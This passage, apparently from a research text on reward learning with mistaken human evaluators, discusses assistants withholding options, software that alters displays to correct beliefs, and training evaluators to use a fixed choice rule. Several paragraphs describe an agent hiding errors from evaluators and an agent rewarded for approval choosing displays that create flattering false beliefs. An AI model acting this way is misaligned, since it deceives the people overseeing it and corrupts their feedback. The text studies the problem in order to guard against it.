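The third reason depends on the sigmoid rule. The better option is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. After reading the long page, a person with β = 1 chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better option is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, earning 3.86 on average. After reading the short page, they treat the better option as worth its average of 4, choose it 98% of the time and earn 3.93. The gain comes entirely from the rule making mistakes more likely when the difference in value is smaller, not from saving reading time. It could disappear if people choose in some other way.

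Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, some of which an assistant could hide. When the assistant knew nothing the person didn't, hiding products did only harm. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding helped, until the assistant concealed too much of what the person could have judged for themselves.

Withholding is less often necessary if the assistant and the human can communicate. If the assistant can send messages freely, it never needs to shorten the list of versions. If the human can too, the assistant doesn't need the trick with the computers either. Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

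A missing line therefore does not prove that the agent has a bad goal, and what an evaluator can infer from it depends on the agent's policy. An evaluator who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, while one who takes the list at face value learns only which versions appear on it. The developer would need a different row of the belief matrix for each of these evaluators, and for any evaluator who switches from one reading to the other during training.

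### Changing the evaluator instead of the calculation

The developer could try to correct the evaluator's false belief instead of accounting for it. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) developed software that changes what people see so that they form accurate beliefs. The software estimates the true situation, predicts what the person would believe after each display it could show, and chooses the display that would bring their belief closest to its estimate.

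The software learns how people interpret displays. It uses much the same method that the researchers used in their earlier lander study to learn people's ideas about physics, except that it asks people after each task what they were trying to do. Twelve people tried the method on four tasks and performed substantially better than they did with unaltered displays. In a lander game, the software learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, possibly because people tend to underestimate tilt.

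The advantage for reward learning would be that evaluators judge what really happened, as with the side view of the robot hand. But the method still needs a model of belief, and that model can go out of date too. Suppose a person reads every tilt as half its true size, so the software shows 40 degrees when the true tilt is 20. If the person then learns to read the indicator correctly, the same display makes them believe the tilt is 40 degrees. Reddy and colleagues assume that people's interpretations stay fixed once the help begins, though they report that adapting tends to improve performance.

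The software also has to detect what happened. If it can recognise a hover, the developer could label the clip "hover". An altered display would be more useful where people misread even a plain label or measurement. The developer should also prevent the agent being trained from choosing the display, since an agent rewarded for approval would have an incentive to choose one that gives evaluators a flattering belief rather than an accurate one.

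Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people turn their values into choices. They taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, so the researchers knew what the participants valued, and then tried to make their choices fit either a rule based on summed rewards or one based on regret. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret worked for both rules, as did training them to calculate it (p < 0.01 in each case). Only the training could work in practice, because a developer who could display the numbers would already know the reward.

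Training people on summed rewards carried over to a second game with different scoring, but training them on regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Regret training also had less room to help, because untrained people's choices already matched regret fairly well.

Rewording the question had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards summed rewards, while asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a game with chance events, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead. People trained on summed rewards followed that rule more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly when tested in the same game.

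An evaluator wouldn't learn from any of this what a silent log means, but a developer could use similar training to prescribe a belief. For example, the developer could ask evaluators to score every silent log as if success were 50% likely, whatever they think of the agent. If evaluators complied, that row of the belief matrix would stay correct however much the agent changed. An evaluator who had just caught the agent hiding an error might find the instruction hard to follow. The developer could check whether evaluators followed it by comparing their scores for silent logs with their scores for open successes and failures, as before.
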